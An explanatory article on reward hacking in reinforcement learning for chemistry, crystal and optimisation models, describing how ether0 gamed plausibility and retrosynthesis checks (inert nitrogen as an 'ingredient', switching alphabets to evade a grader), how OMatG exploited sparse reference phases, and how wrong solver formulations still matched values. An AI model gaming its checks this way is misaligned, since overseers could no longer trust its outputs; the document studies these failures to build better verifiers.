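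To make this fast enough for training, they used a Bloom filter, a compact way to record which items belong to a set. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. To add a fragment, the program runs it through several mathematical functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and changes those positions to 1. To look up a fragment, the program applies the same functions and checks those positions. If any contains a 0, the fragment is definitely not in the set. Otherwise it almost certainly is, although other fragments may have set those positions to 1 by coincidence.

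*molbloom*, White's Bloom filter for checking whether a molecule is on sale, has a measured error rate of 0.0003 and takes about 500 nanoseconds per look-up. An error rate this low matters little for a single answer, but an unknown molecule that passes by coincidence will pass every time, so in principle training could reinforce it like any other false positive.

The fragment filter is much harder to exploit than the handwritten rules, and the team considered it essential. Its main drawback is that the policy gets no reward for a ring that nobody has made before, however sensible, although it can still combine known parts in new ways. The six-nitrogen compound in *Nature* would probably have failed too. Narayanan and colleagues call the filter relatively conservative, and it rejected many answers in the formula and string-completion tasks. This is probably acceptable for a model meant to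 suggest molecules that a laboratory can make soon, but it would be a serious restriction for one meant to discover new kinds of chemistry.

The filter also has false positives because it examines only small neighbourhoods of atoms. It passes a chain of 200 carbons as easily as a chain of ten, because every fragment looks like part of an ordinary fat. It can also pass a molecule with an amine at one end and an acid chloride at the other. Both groups are common, but they react with each other, so the compound would not last long in storage.

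### Why nitro groups still spread

A nitro group is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms. It occurs in many real compounds, so the filter accepts it in most surroundings, but drug designers usually avoid it because it can be toxic. Narayanan and colleagues noticed that far too many of ether0's molecules contained one.

In the string-completion task, suppose the policy receives `CC(=O)Nc1ccc(` and has to complete it into a valid molecule. Adding `O)cc1` gives paracetamol. Adding `[N+](=O)[O-])cc1` gives 4-nitroacetanilide, a real chemical but not a medicine. Both pass and earn the same reward, so the reward does little to discourage nitro groups. In tasks with a fixed formula, a nitro group is also useful because it adds one nitrogen and two oxygens at once while replacing a single hydrogen.

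Narayanan and colleagues listed features they wanted to make rarer, including nitro groups and saturated chains of seven or more carbons. Peroxides and hydrazines are also on the list, so the filter alone had evidently not removed them. This is unsurprising because some useful compounds contain these groups, such as the malaria drug artemisinin, which owes its effect to a peroxide.

They acted against these features at two points. After the first phase, they trained a single general model on correct answers from the separate copies. For most of the design tasks, they excluded answers with an unwanted feature. They could not do this for string completion because too few answers would have remained, which suggests the problem was widespread in that task.

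The general model then went through its own reinforcement learning. In the last 50 of 434 steps, a correct answer without any of the unwanted features earned a bonus of 1, so it received 2 in total. The aim was to discourage the features without treating the answers as wrong. Under GRPO, the effect depends on the rest of the group:

| Rewards of the four answers | Advantage of a correct answer with a nitro group |
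|---|---|
| One clean (2), one nitro (1), two wrong (0, 0) | +0.30 |
| Two clean (2, 2), two nitro (1, 1) | −1.00 |
| Four nitro (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |

Training still reinforces the nitro answer when the policy often fails, but suppresses it once the policy usually succeeds, even though the answer's reward is positive. If all the answers being compared contain a nitro group, the bonus has no effect.

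### Ingredients that take no part in the reaction

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to simpler ones that react to form it. The blog post *links for july* reproduces one of ether0's prompts, which asks for a commercially feasible one-step route to `Cc1cccc(CN(C)CC(C)O)c1O`. A chemist might use a reducing agent to join two smaller molecules that suppliers sell, 2-hydroxy-3-methylbenzaldehyde and 1-(methylamino)propan-2-ol.

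The policy found easier ways to earn the reward. White described the sequence in the Latent Space interview:

| Rule about the ingredients | What the policy proposed |
|---|---|
| None | Buy the target with one atom missing, then add the atom |
| At least one must be on sale | Add nitrogen, which is on sale but does not react |
| At least one must be on sale and take part | Use a common acid to move a single atom |

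At each stage, the hard part of the synthesis was already done in an ingredient that nobody sells. The team had at first chosen not to require that every ingredient be on sale, because chemists sometimes order custom-made ones. They later added the requirement, and White built a Bloom filter of purchasable compounds so that the check would not slow down training. The requirement rejects some realistic routes, but it makes the policy start from materials that a laboratory can get.

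Purchasable ingredients may not react to give the target. The reward therefore also requires that the Molecular Transformer, a neural network trained on nearly 480,000 reactions from patents, predict the target as the product. This network was right only 64.1% of the time on the researchers' own test of reaction prediction.

Most of the network's errors probably cause false negatives, because a wrong prediction will rarely match the target. The network may also be more accurate on the retrosynthesis problems, since the researchers generated those targets from well-established reaction types. But when it wrongly predicts that a set of ingredients will produce the target, training reinforces the choice of those ingredients, and neither the catalogue nor RDKit can detect the mistake.

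This is a wider problem in the field. *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* (2025) shows a specialised model proposing a reaction that a trained chemist would immediately recognise as grossly wrong. It recommends scoring reactions with a varied group of models instead of one. That should help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Some shortcuts had nothing to do with the verifier. In one case, White's team had accidentally sorted the ingredients alphabetically in the training data but not in the test data. The policy had learned to rely on that order, so it failed on the test data. The researchers first suspected the algorithm and its settings.

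### What ether0 achieved

Despite these problems, reinforcement learning taught the model a good deal of chemistry. Narayanan and colleagues compared it with general-purpose models such as OpenAI's o1, specialised chemistry models and four human contractors, who could use a drawing program but not the internet. The model was the most accurate on every task that required a molecule or reaction as the answer. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1%, close to o1's 52.2%.

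The clearest result is in predicting reaction products, where an answer must match the recorded product exactly. After 46,000 training examples, ether0 reached 70% accuracy, while the Molecular Transformer reached 64.1%. The Molecular Transformer had seen ten times as many reactions, though from a different collection, which put it at some disadvantage. When retrained on ether0's smaller data set, it stayed below 30%.

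ether0's lead on design tasks is harder to interpret because the evaluation also used the plausibility filter. ether0 had trained against this filter for thousands of steps, while the other models and the contractors had not. Some of their rejected molecules may have been sound but contained an unfamiliar ring, so part of the lead could come from ether0's training against the filter. The reaction prediction result is unaffected because that task does not use the filter.

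The improvement was also narrow. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues report that ether0 does poorly on ChemBench, a standard test of chemical knowledge, and cannot hold a conversation.

Up to 90% of the groups in a batch gave no useful training signal, because the answers in each group were all right or all wrong. On one task, accuracy stayed at zero for about 100 steps before a few answers happened to be correct and the policy began to improve. To increase the share of useful groups, the researchers kept a pool of problems that had recently drawn both right and wrong answers, and took part of each batch from it. In a test on reaction prediction, the share stayed above 40% with the pool and fell to nearly 20% without it.

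### False claims behind correct answers

The reward depends only on the final molecule, so false statements in the reasoning do not lower it. Suppose the policy outputs glycerol for the C3H8O3 request, but its explanation describes glycerol as having two alcohol groups and an ether, when it has three alcohol groups and no ether. The answer still receives the full reward, and the update reinforces every token of the explanation as well as the answer.

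Training did little to discourage such claims. The policy's first examples of reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model that solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the tasks. Narayanan and colleagues kept examples with wrong answers because this stage was meant to teach the format and style of reasoning. On the hardest tasks, nearly all the examples must therefore have contained reasoning that led to the wrong molecule.

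The reasoning then got worse during reinforcement learning, even as the answers improved. Made-up chemicals, text in other languages and passages unrelated to the problem became more common, particularly in the naming, solubility and retrosynthesis tasks. Some inventions were harmless, as in a correct solution where the policy, which had apparently not learned the name azaleatin, called the compound "Quercetin-C", meaning quercetin with an extra methyl group. Others are harder to interpret, such as the word "reductamol", which appeared around step 50 and then recurred regularly.

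Before training the general model, the researchers had another language model grade the reasoning and removed the worst examples, which raised accuracy by a few percentage points. But once the filter had removed Arabic characters, the policy began to use Cyrillic ones, and the team had to add a separate check for other alphabets.

The grader's instructions covered formatting, typing errors and relevance, and explicitly excluded the accuracy of scientific claims. A fluent explanation with an invented functional group could therefore get the top grade. Chemists who reviewed samples found the reasoning generally coherent, but that doesn't establish that each claim about a structure was true.

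A version of ether0 trained to answer without reasoning was less accurate on most tasks, although reasoning had no clear benefit for solubility or string completion. Reasoning can evidently improve the answers without reliably describing the chemistry, so a chemist should not treat a correct molecule as evidence that the explanation is right.

Claims about structure are among the easier ones to check. RDKit can count the alcohol groups in glycerol, whether the claimed number appears in an explanation or an answer. But a program would first have to extract the claims from ordinary prose, probably with another language model that could misread them. If the reward were the share of claims that are true, a policy could also raise its score by stating only obvious facts, such as that glycerol contains carbon.

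## Crystals that look stable because the comparison set is thin

When researchers train models to design crystals, their checks usually account for energy, unlike the checks that passed ether0's peroxides and nitrogen chains. A program estimates the energy of each proposed crystal and compares it with the energies of known materials made from the same elements. An unstable crystal can still pass if the database is missing the lower-energy materials that would show it to be unstable.

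Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, used GRPO to train OMatG, a crystal generator, on such a reward and recorded how the model exploited each version of it. OMatG starts with atoms in random positions and no elements assigned, then moves the atoms and assigns their elements over 63 small steps. It draws each element from a probability distribution, much as a language model draws a token, so a training update can directly raise or lower the probability of choosing a given element. Earlier reinforcement learning on generators of this kind kept the elements fixed or influenced them only indirectly.

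### Energy above the convex hull

A crystal's *formation energy* is its energy per atom relative to the pure elements it contains, so pure elements in their most stable form have a formation energy of 0. Suppose the compound AB has a formation energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a model proposes a new crystal, A3B, at −0.20 eV per atom.

The candidate is more stable than a mixture of pure A and pure B, but it could also separate into AB and leftover A. Half of its atoms would end up in AB and half in pure A, with an average energy of

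½ · (−0.50) + ½ · 0 = −0.25 eV/atom

The candidate's energy is 0.05 eV/atom higher than this mixture's, so it would release energy by separating into the mixture. On a plot of formation energy against composition, the *convex hull* is the line marking the lowest energies that known phases (distinct crystal structures) and their mixtures can reach. The candidate's height above that line is its energy above the hull, E_hull.

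The result depends on which phases are in the reference set. The last row of the table adds a hypothetical compound, A2B, that also lies at −0.50:

| Reference set | Hull at the composition A3B | E_hull of the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | −0.20 |
| A, B and AB | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| A, B, AB and A2B | −0.375 | +0.175 |

The candidate is the same in every row. Without AB in the reference set, it looks like a discovery, 0.20 eV/atom below the hull. Adding a reference phase can lower the hull or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, so missing phases can only make a crystal look more stable than it is.

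Real materials can also look stable because the comparison set is small. *LeMat-GenBench*, a benchmark for crystal generators by Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), uses a reference set of about five million structures. One generator, PLaID++, had 27.2% of its structures judged stable against a much smaller set, but only 6.4% against the large one. *One phase can overturn a stability verdict* (2026) describes how a single phase can change the result for a compound of magnesium, iridium and hydrogen, on which published calculations disagree.

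Crystals slightly above the hull can still exist. Diamond does, for example, although graphite is more stable. Researchers therefore often count anything up to 0.1 eV/atom above the hull as *metastable*. Betala and colleagues call this range a heuristic, because a crystal within it may still be unstable to small movements of its atoms.

### A fixed potential cannot find missing competitors

Density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for calculating these energies, approximately solves the quantum mechanics of electrons. DFT is slow, so Prakash and colleagues used UMA, a machine-learned potential, which is a neural network trained on DFT results to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Its weights stay fixed while the generator trains, so its predictions are repeatable, but they are approximate.

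UMA also supplies the energies of the reference phases, so some of its errors can cancel. Betala and colleagues tested how well UMA identified structures that DFT places within 0.01 eV/atom of the hull. Its F1 score was 0.67 when they compared its energies with a DFT hull and 0.83 when they used UMA energies for the hull as well. But even a perfect potential would not reveal that AB is missing, because it calculates energies only for the structures it is given.

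### Five exploits and the changes they prompted

Prakash and colleagues went through five reward designs before they arrived at one that held:

| Reward for | What the policy produced | Change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms that barely move when a program lowers the crystal's energy | Structures that stayed in place but had implausible energies | Use energy instead |
| Low formation energy | Strongly bonded fluorides far above the hull | Use E_hull instead |
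| Low E_hull, without limit | Lithium–oxygen compositions apparently far below the hull | No extra reward below the hull |
| Low E_hull with this limit, plus a geometry score | Oxygen–fluorine compounds with few reference phases | No credit when references are sparse |
| As above, plus novelty and diversity | Pure elements in new packings | A penalty for single elements |

The fluorides show why a low formation energy is a poor substitute for stability. Fluorine bonds strongly with many metals, and over 350 rounds of training the share of structures containing it rose from 14% to 91%. The median formation energy fell to −2.31 eV/atom, but the median E_hull was 1.08 eV/atom because other combinations of the same elements were more stable.

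The next reward was −E_hull, with no upper limit. For the A3B candidate, this reward would be −0.05 with AB in the reference set and +0.20 without it. The policy moved towards a narrow family of lithium–oxygen compositions, partly because of errors in UMA and partly because the reference set contained few competing phases.

Prakash and colleagues then clipped the stability term:

r_stab = −min(max(E_hull, 0), 1)

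A crystal on the hull and one apparently far below it now both score 0. This removes the incentive to search for impossibly low energies, but a thin reference set still gives an advantage. Without AB in the reference set, the A3B candidate still scores 0, the highest possible value, instead of −0.05. The policy moved to oxygen–fluorine compounds, and by the end the median structure had only three reference phases on or near its hull. A KL penalty on the choice of elements made little difference. The share of structures with fluorine rose from 12% to 60% with the penalty, and from 11% to 59% without it.

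The researchers therefore withheld credit from any structure with fewer than 12 reference phases within 0.001 eV/atom of the hull. They considered such a result unreliable but not necessarily wrong, so they did not penalize it. Instead, they treated the structure as *abstaining*, setting its advantage to zero and excluding its reward from the group's mean and standard deviation.

Excluding uncertain outputs created a new exploit here, although it had seemed a reasonable way to handle the unresolved checks in MooseBench. Updates make a below-average structure with plenty of references less probable, but they don't directly discourage one that is excluded for having too few. During training, the share of structures with sparse references rose from 19% to 58%, and almost all of the increase came from single elements.

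Magnesium atoms, for example, normally stack in a hexagonal pattern, but a cubic packing has nearly the same energy. The hull for a single element is based on only one or two phases, and no structure in the database matched the cubic packing. The benchmark therefore counted it as metastable, unique and novel (mSUN), although it is only a different arrangement of a familiar metal.

The benchmark scores 2,500 structures from each model. Without a guard against single elements, training raised the number that counted as mSUN from 336 to 939. But 502 of the 939 (53.5%) were single elements, and the number of compounds rose only from 329 to 437. Other evaluation methods had the same gap. The evaluation code of MatterGen, another crystal generator, accepted 16 of 20 of these single-element packings as stable, unique and novel.

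The problem also appeared in a second version of OMatG trained on about 20 times as much data. This version initially had no single elements among its mSUN structures, but after reinforcement learning without the guard, it had 104 per 1,000 structures generated.

The final guard gives every single-element structure a stability score of −1, the same as a compound 1 eV/atom above the hull. This reduced single elements to 4 of the 1,138 mSUN structures (0.4%). Penalising every structure with sparse references also removed them, but lowered the overall yield from 45.5% to 33.6%. This broader penalty also discourages exploration of little-studied chemistry, where some of the real discoveries may be.

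The guard counts how many elements a structure contains, not their proportions. One of the final model's structures that the researchers checked with DFT was HgK19, which has 19 potassium atoms for every mercury atom. If replacing one of 20 potassium atoms with mercury raises the total energy by 1 eV, the increase is only 0.05 eV per atom, which is well within the metastable range. Nearly pure elements can therefore pass for much the same reason as pure ones. The researchers chose their DFT sample partly by category, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such structures are.

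The complete reward is

r = −1 + c · (r_stab + r_creat + 1) + 0.4 · r_div

Here r_creat is 1 for a structure that is both unique and novel, and 0 for one that is neither. The factor c falls from 1 to 0 as a composition appears more often in a group, and r_div rewards structures that bring the range of compositions in the batch closer to that of known materials. A structure more than 0.1 eV/atom below the hull also gets a stability score of −1, because an energy that low probably reflects a failure of UMA.

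### How much the training improved

With this reward, the mSUN yield rose from 13.4% to 45.5%. The table also shows how many of the structures have at least 12 reference phases. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Model | mSUN structures (of 2,500) | Share with sparse references | Number with enough references |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMatG before reinforcement learning | 336 (13.4%) | 21.7% | 263 |
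| Best-of-N selection | 192 (7.7%) | 0% | 192 |
| Trained with elements frozen | 245 (9.8%) | 12.2% | 215 |
| Trained without the single-element guard | 939 (37.6%) | 63.4% | 344 |
| Trained with the complete reward | 1,138 (45.5%) | 23.5% | 871 |
| Chemeleon2 | 915 (36.6%) | 7.9% | 843 |
| Chemeleon2 with the complete reward | 1,093 (43.7%) | 2.1% | 1,070 |

The number of structures with enough references more than tripled, so the improvement does not depend on sparse references. The unguarded run had a high overall score but gained few such structures.

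Best-of-N selection tests whether sampling more from the original model would have worked as well as reinforcement learning. Prakash and colleagues generated 47,795 structures, about as many as in a training run, and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores. Because this selection ignored novelty, most of the structures it kept were already known, and only 7.7% counted as mSUN. At the original model's rate of 13.4%, the larger sample should contain about 6,400 mSUN structures, so a filter that also checked for novelty might have filled all 2,500 places. Reinforcement learning still has an advantage, because the trained model can keep producing good candidates with less filtering.

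In the frozen-composition control, training could change the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell, but not the elements. The yield fell to 9.8%, which suggests that most of the gain came from choosing better combinations of elements. This run also left out the rewards for novelty and diversity, so their absence may explain part of the drop.

Park and Walsh (2025) present the crystal generator Chemeleon2 in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning*. They also trained it with GRPO, but a fixed decoder chooses the elements, so training affects that choice only indirectly. The trained OMatG produces 223 more mSUN structures than Chemeleon2 overall, but only about 28 more among those with enough references. Chemeleon2 does best on this measure when trained with OMatG's reward. Each combination of reward and generator was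 run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The gain is also confined to structures slightly above the hull. The number of unique and novel structures on or below the hull was 8 before training and 7 after. A structure at 0.02 eV/atom scores only 0.02 less than one on the hull, so the reward does little to favor reaching the hull. The share of structures that passed the benchmark's basic validity checks fell from 94.1% to 69.8%.

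Average formation energy rose from −0.73 to −0.06 eV/atom, so the policy had moved towards weakly bound combinations. Some of the structures checked with DFT combine chemically similar metals, such as neodymium, thulium and yttrium in Nd8TmY. Mixing such metals changes the energy very little, so the structures easily stay near the hull. In practice, the metals may form a disordered alloy instead of the proposed crystal. Betala and colleagues note that most generators ignore this kind of disorder.

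### What DFT could and could not confirm

The researchers used DFT to check 67 structures from several models that UMA had rated as well referenced. DFT and UMA agreed on whether 63 of them were metastable, and their E_hull values differed by 0.016 eV/atom on average. For the final model alone, they agreed on 20 of 22. One of these agreements means little, because both methods put Co10Ho above the threshold but gave very different E_hull values, 0.101 eV/atom from UMA and 0.283 eV/atom from DFT.

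DFT and UMA also agreed on 19 of 21 structures with sparse references, but this does not establish whether those structures are metastable, because the DFT hull comes from the same database and lacks the same competing phases. In the A3B example, DFT could confirm that the candidate lies at −0.20 while AB is still missing from the hull. Testing metastability would require finding the plausible competitors and calculating their energies as well.

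Which structures have enough references is uncertain. Prakash and colleagues applied the threshold of 12 reference phases to the UMA hull, but about half of the 67 structures classed as well-referenced have fewer than 12 on the DFT hull.

### When the reward resembles the benchmark

The reward and the benchmark measure many of the same things. Both give higher scores to novel and unique structures, and both measure stability against hulls built from the same database. UMA provides the energies for the reward and is also one of the benchmark's three potentials. The benchmark counts a structure as metastable only if at least two of the three predict that it is. A high benchmark score is therefore partly a sign that the policy learned to maximise its reward.

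To measure part of this overlap, the researchers trained a version without the term for novelty and uniqueness. It still reached 39.3%, keeping about 80% of the full gain. The benchmark's novelty test is also stricter than the reward's because it uses the full database instead of the generator's much smaller training set. But the version without the novelty term still trained on stability, the remaining part of mSUN. DFT independently checks the energies, but no part of the evaluation compensates for phases missing from the database.

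Even a large reference set would not reveal a lack of variety among the generated crystals. Park and Walsh found that, without a reward for diversity, Chemeleon2 kept producing almost the same composition. Small changes in geometry were enough for the copies to count as unique and novel.

The number of structures in the test matters too. Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026), in *DAMi*, trained another crystal generator and measured the share of its structures that were stable, unique and novel. They counted only structures with at least two elements, which excludes repacked pure metals. With a weak KL penalty, this share was 21.5% in a sample of 2,000 but 3.2% in a sample of 100,000, because the model kept generating the same structures. For the original model, the shares were 12.7% and 9.4%. A test with 2,500 structures could therefore favour a model that finds far fewer new crystals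 in a long search.

### Training on DFT directly, and an earlier potential-based reward

Replacing the learned potential with DFT would remove one source of error. Govindarajan, Reymond and colleagues (2025) did this in *CrystalGym*, where a policy chooses the elements for a fixed crystal structure with four to eight atoms. DFT then calculates one property, such as density, stiffness or band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to conduct electricity). For a calculated band gap p and a target p̂, the reward is

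r = exp(−(p − p̂)²)

or −1 if the calculation fails, as more than 20% of band-gap calculations do.

With a target of 1.12 eV, a material with no band gap still receives a reward of about 0.29, while a failed calculation receives −1. Policies trained with PPO learned to avoid failures but settled on materials with no band gap. DFT adds to the problem because it systematically underestimates band gaps.

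Govindarajan and colleagues also did not reward stability or let the atoms relax into better positions. Many of the resulting crystals had positive formation energies, meaning they were less stable than the pure elements. The researchers do not claim that the crystals are stable or easy to make.

Computing time is another obstacle. A band-gap calculation takes about 20 seconds, so running one after another for the 48,000 structures in OMatG's training would take 11 days. The training run itself took about eight hours on one graphics processor, including the relaxation of every structure.

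For this reason, an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning for Materials Design* (Cao and Wang, 2026), used a learned potential called Orb to train the crystal generator CrystalFormer with −E_hull as the reward. The share of structures less than 0.1 eV/atom above the hull rose from 44.7% to 73.4%, and the share that were also unique and novel rose from 15.3% to 21.6%.

Like the reward that drove OMatG towards lithium and oxygen, this one had no lower limit on E_hull, but the published results show no similar collapse. The KL penalty or the different generator may have helped. The reported yields pool structures that have many reference phases with those that have few, so some of the improvement could still come from thin comparisons. Cao and Wang ask what the "verifiable ground truth reward" should be in materials science, since a crystal can score well and still fail a DFT check or an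 experiment.

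## Optimisation solvers and right answers from wrong models

Whether a crystal is judged stable can depend on phases missing from the database. Optimisation problems look easier to grade, because a well-posed problem has a single best value and a solver can compute it. Several teams therefore reward a policy when its program returns the known best value. This check is much stronger than checking only that the program runs, but a program that describes the wrong problem can still return the right value.

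### From a word problem to a formulation

Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, give a typical task. A golf course has to transport at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries four guests, a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. The policy translates this into a *formulation*, which consists of variables, an objective and constraints. With x golf carts and y pull carts, it is

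minimise x + y
subject to 4x + y ≥ 80 and x ≤ 0.6(x + y), with x and y non-negative whole numbers

The policy then writes a Python program that passes the formulation to a solver, such as the commercial package Gurobi. The solver returns 29 carts (17 golf carts and 12 pull carts) and guarantees that no smaller number satisfies the constraints.

This guarantee covers only the constraints in the program. The solver returns 20 carts if the policy leaves out the 60% rule and 28.57 if the policy allows fractions of a cart, and it reports both results as optimal. Comparing them with the reference value of 29 exposes both mistakes.

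### Solver-Informed RL

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Informed RL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on this kind of comparison. The reward in their system, SIRL, is a sum of up to four parts:

| Part | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 | The reasoning, formulation and code are in the required blocks |
| Execution | 1 | The code runs |
| Accuracy | 2 | The value is within 0.01 of the reference |
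| Bonus (second stage of training only) | 1 | The value is right and the formulation uses an advanced technique, such as yes-or-no variables |

In the first stage, a golf cart program without the 60% rule scores 1.5 out of 3.5. The bonus does not depend on whether the problem needs the advanced technique, so in principle a policy could earn it by adding a yes-or-no variable that does nothing.

The training problems are synthetic, and the reference values come from a vote. A language model answers each problem in ten roles, such as "optimisation analyst", and each response receives the score

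S = √n_value + √n_direction + √n_binary + √n_integer

Each n is the number of responses that agree with the response being scored on one feature: the value, whether to maximise or minimise, the number of yes-or-no variables, or the number of other whole-number variables. The value from the highest-scoring response becomes the reference.

Suppose four responses to the golf cart problem allow fractions and return 28.57. Of the other six, which use whole numbers, three return 29, two return 20 and one returns 30. A plain vote would choose 28.57, but the score is higher for 29 (10.51 against 10.32) because most responses agree that the variables are whole numbers. If most responses omit the same constraint, their wrong answer can still become the reference.

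Chen and colleagues then dropped every problem that a larger model answered correctly in at least eight of ten attempts, and trained on 10,000 of the remaining 70,000. Removing these easy problems probably also raised the share of problems with wrong reference answers, because such problems look hard when correct answers to them are marked wrong.

The table shows the percentage of correct values on five benchmarks, which range from simple textbook exercises (NL4OPT) to industrial cases (IndustryOR) and complex synthetic problems (OptMATH):

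| Benchmark | Before training | SIRL | DeepSeek-V3 | SIRL programs that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4OPT | 65.7 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 100.0 |
| MAMO Easy | 81.9 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 100.0 |
| MAMO Complex | 17.1 | 62.1 | 51.1 | 97.2 |
| IndustryOR | 19.0 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 96.0 |
| OptMATH | 4.1 | 29.0 | 32.6 | 88.1 |

Training brought the small model level with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The last column shows why the accuracy part of the reward matters. On IndustryOR, nearly all of SIRL's programs run, but about two-thirds of those give a wrong value.

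### Credit for running and credit for the right value

Later systems differ in whether they reward a program that merely runs. OMSO (Guan and colleagues) gives a small reward f for format and 1 for the correct outcome. *PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward but lets the policy run and revise its code over up to eight turns. OPT-Zero, from *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scores the code and the written formulation separately. Its code score gives weight w to the right value and the rest to running.

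| Program | SIRL (first stage) | OMSO | PEARL | OPT-Zero (code score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0.5 | f | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Runs, wrong value | 1.5 | f | 0.3 | 1 − w |
| Runs, right value | 3.5 | f + 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

(The table assumes the correct format and, for PEARL, at least one attempt to use the tool.)

Credit for running matters most on hard problems. Suppose none of the sampled programs finds the right value, but half of them run. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, OPT-Zero's code score then reinforces the wrong formulations that run as strongly as a pure execution reward would, whatever the size of the credit, provided 1 − w exceeds 0.1. With the OMSO and PEARL rewards, all the programs score the same, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. Credit for running may be worthwhile despite this early in training, when most programs crash, but less so once nearly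 all of them run.

OMSO also includes problems whose correct answer is that no solution exists. The check is weak for these problems because a program with any contradictory pair of constraints gets the full reward, even if the contradiction does not come from the problem.

Lu and colleagues' results show that a policy can learn well without a reward for execution alone. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.7% across eight benchmarks, up from 36.3% with the same tools before training. They also retrained SIRL on PEARL's problems from a different starting model. SIRL reached 57.2%, while PEARL reached 67.9% from the same starting model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of rewarding execution, because PEARL also learns from feedback over several turns. After training, crashes made up a smaller share of PEARL's failures, and wrong values made up a larger share.

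### Self-play and checks on the written formulation

OPT-Zero needs no training problems. A single language model alternates between two roles, Proposer and Solver. The Proposer writes a word problem with a formulation and code, and Gurobi solves the formulation to obtain the reference value. The Solver is given only the word problem and writes its own formulation and code. A program checks the Solver's formulation for missing parts, solves it independently of the code, and compares both the resulting value and the code's output with the reference value.

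Solving the two separately can reveal code that does not implement its own formulation. *OptArgus* (2026) describes this error in inventory planning. The stock at the end of a period should satisfy

I_t = I_(t−1) + q_t − d_t

where q_t is the quantity ordered and d_t the demand. If the formulation contains this equation but the code never adds it, stock can appear from nowhere and the code finds an unrealistically cheap plan. The formulation and the code then give different values. If the equation is missing from both, only the comparison with the reference can expose the error.

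That reference comes from the Proposer, and no one checks that the Proposer's formulation matches its word problem. If the Proposer mentions the 60% rule in the golf cart problem but omits it from the formulation, the reference becomes 20. A Solver that applies the rule correctly gets 29 but loses the credit for the right value, while one that also omits the rule gets full marks. Both roles use the same weights, so they are quite likely to make the same omissions. Even so, Jiang and colleagues report that OPT-Zero performs as well on outside benchmarks as systems trained on curated data, so such errors evidently do not dominate.

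The tolerance can also let a wrong formulation pass. During training, OPT-Zero accepts values within 1% of the reference. With 800 guests instead of 80, the golf course needs 287 carts, and a formulation that wrongly allows fractions of a cart gives 285.7, which is less than 0.5% below the reference.

### A missing constraint that leaves the value unchanged

Omitted constraints are a common mistake. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) attributes 37.3% of errors on NL4OPT and 20.0% on MAMO Complex to them. Value matching catches an omission only if it changes the best value. Consider a factory that makes quantities x and y of two products:

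maximise 3x + 2y
subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2, with x and y non-negative

The best value is 11, at x = 3 and y = 1. To prove that no plan does better, add twice the first constraint to the second:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 · 4 + 3, so 3x + 2y ≤ 11

The proof never uses the limit on y. A program that omits this limit therefore returns the same plan and the same value, and the solver's guarantee holds for both programs. Value matching gives both the full reward, so training does not favour the complete one.

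The omission matters when the data change. If the price of y rises from 2 to 5, the best plan is x = 2 and y = 2, worth 16. Without the limit, the program's solution is four units of y, worth 20 on paper, although the factory can make only two. *FLARE* (2026) makes this point about reformulations in general, noting that people reuse a formulation on new data, so one that passes a check on one set of data can fail on the next.

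### Re-solving with changed data

A stronger test changes the numbers, solves both formulations again and compares the values each time. Not every change exposes the missing limit:

| Change | Complete formulation | Without the limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| Price of x from 3 to 4 | 14 | 14 |
| Price of y from 2 to 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Limit on x from 3 to 1 | 7 | 9 |
| Limit on y from 2 to 0 | 9 | 11 |

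The two values stay equal for any price of y up to 3, so a test that varied this price by up to 50% would miss the error. Changing each limit in turn is more reliable, particularly if the changes are large enough to alter the best plan.

The test needs a reference formulation to solve again, or a rule for how the answer should respond, such as that lowering a limit can never raise the best profit, rather than only a stored value. The testing program also has to match the numbers in the generated code to the quantities they represent. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that ReLoop, an earlier testing system, asks a language model to do this matching. In the paper's own approach, a language model first lists the quantities in the word problem, such as "limit on y: 2". The formulation must refer to entries in this list, and the system rejects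 any formulation that leaves one out. It would therefore catch the missing limit without solving anything, provided the list is complete.

*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) compares two formulations exactly, by checking whether they allow the same decisions, so it does not need to find a change that reveals a difference. One point that only one formulation allows is enough to show that they differ. In the factory problem, x = 0 and y = 4 is such a point, whatever the prices. To show that they agree, the system derives each constraint of one from a weighted sum of the other's constraints, much like the proof that 11 is the maximum. When it can do neither, it reports the result as unknown.

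This also avoids some false negatives. *SOVER* (2026) notes that equivalent formulations can have different values if one scales its objective. For example, value matching rejects a program that returns 1,100 because it reports the factory's profit in cents. FLARE uses theorem proving to cover all possible data, so the hard part becomes stating the right theorem.

### How often a matching value is misleading

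Lu and colleagues acknowledge that formulations with too few or too many constraints can earn their reward, but they did not measure how often this happens. Other researchers have checked formulations by hand, with fairly reassuring results. *OptMATH* (2025) accepted a generated problem for its training set only if two independent routes gave the same value. A manual check of 1% of the accepted problems found 99.6% of those checked to be accurate. In *OptiMind*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had experts inspect 30 programs with matching values from a policy trained on value matching, and all 30 formulations were correct. A sample this small cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 10%, but it suggests that training had not taught the policy to reach right values from wrong formulations on a large scale.

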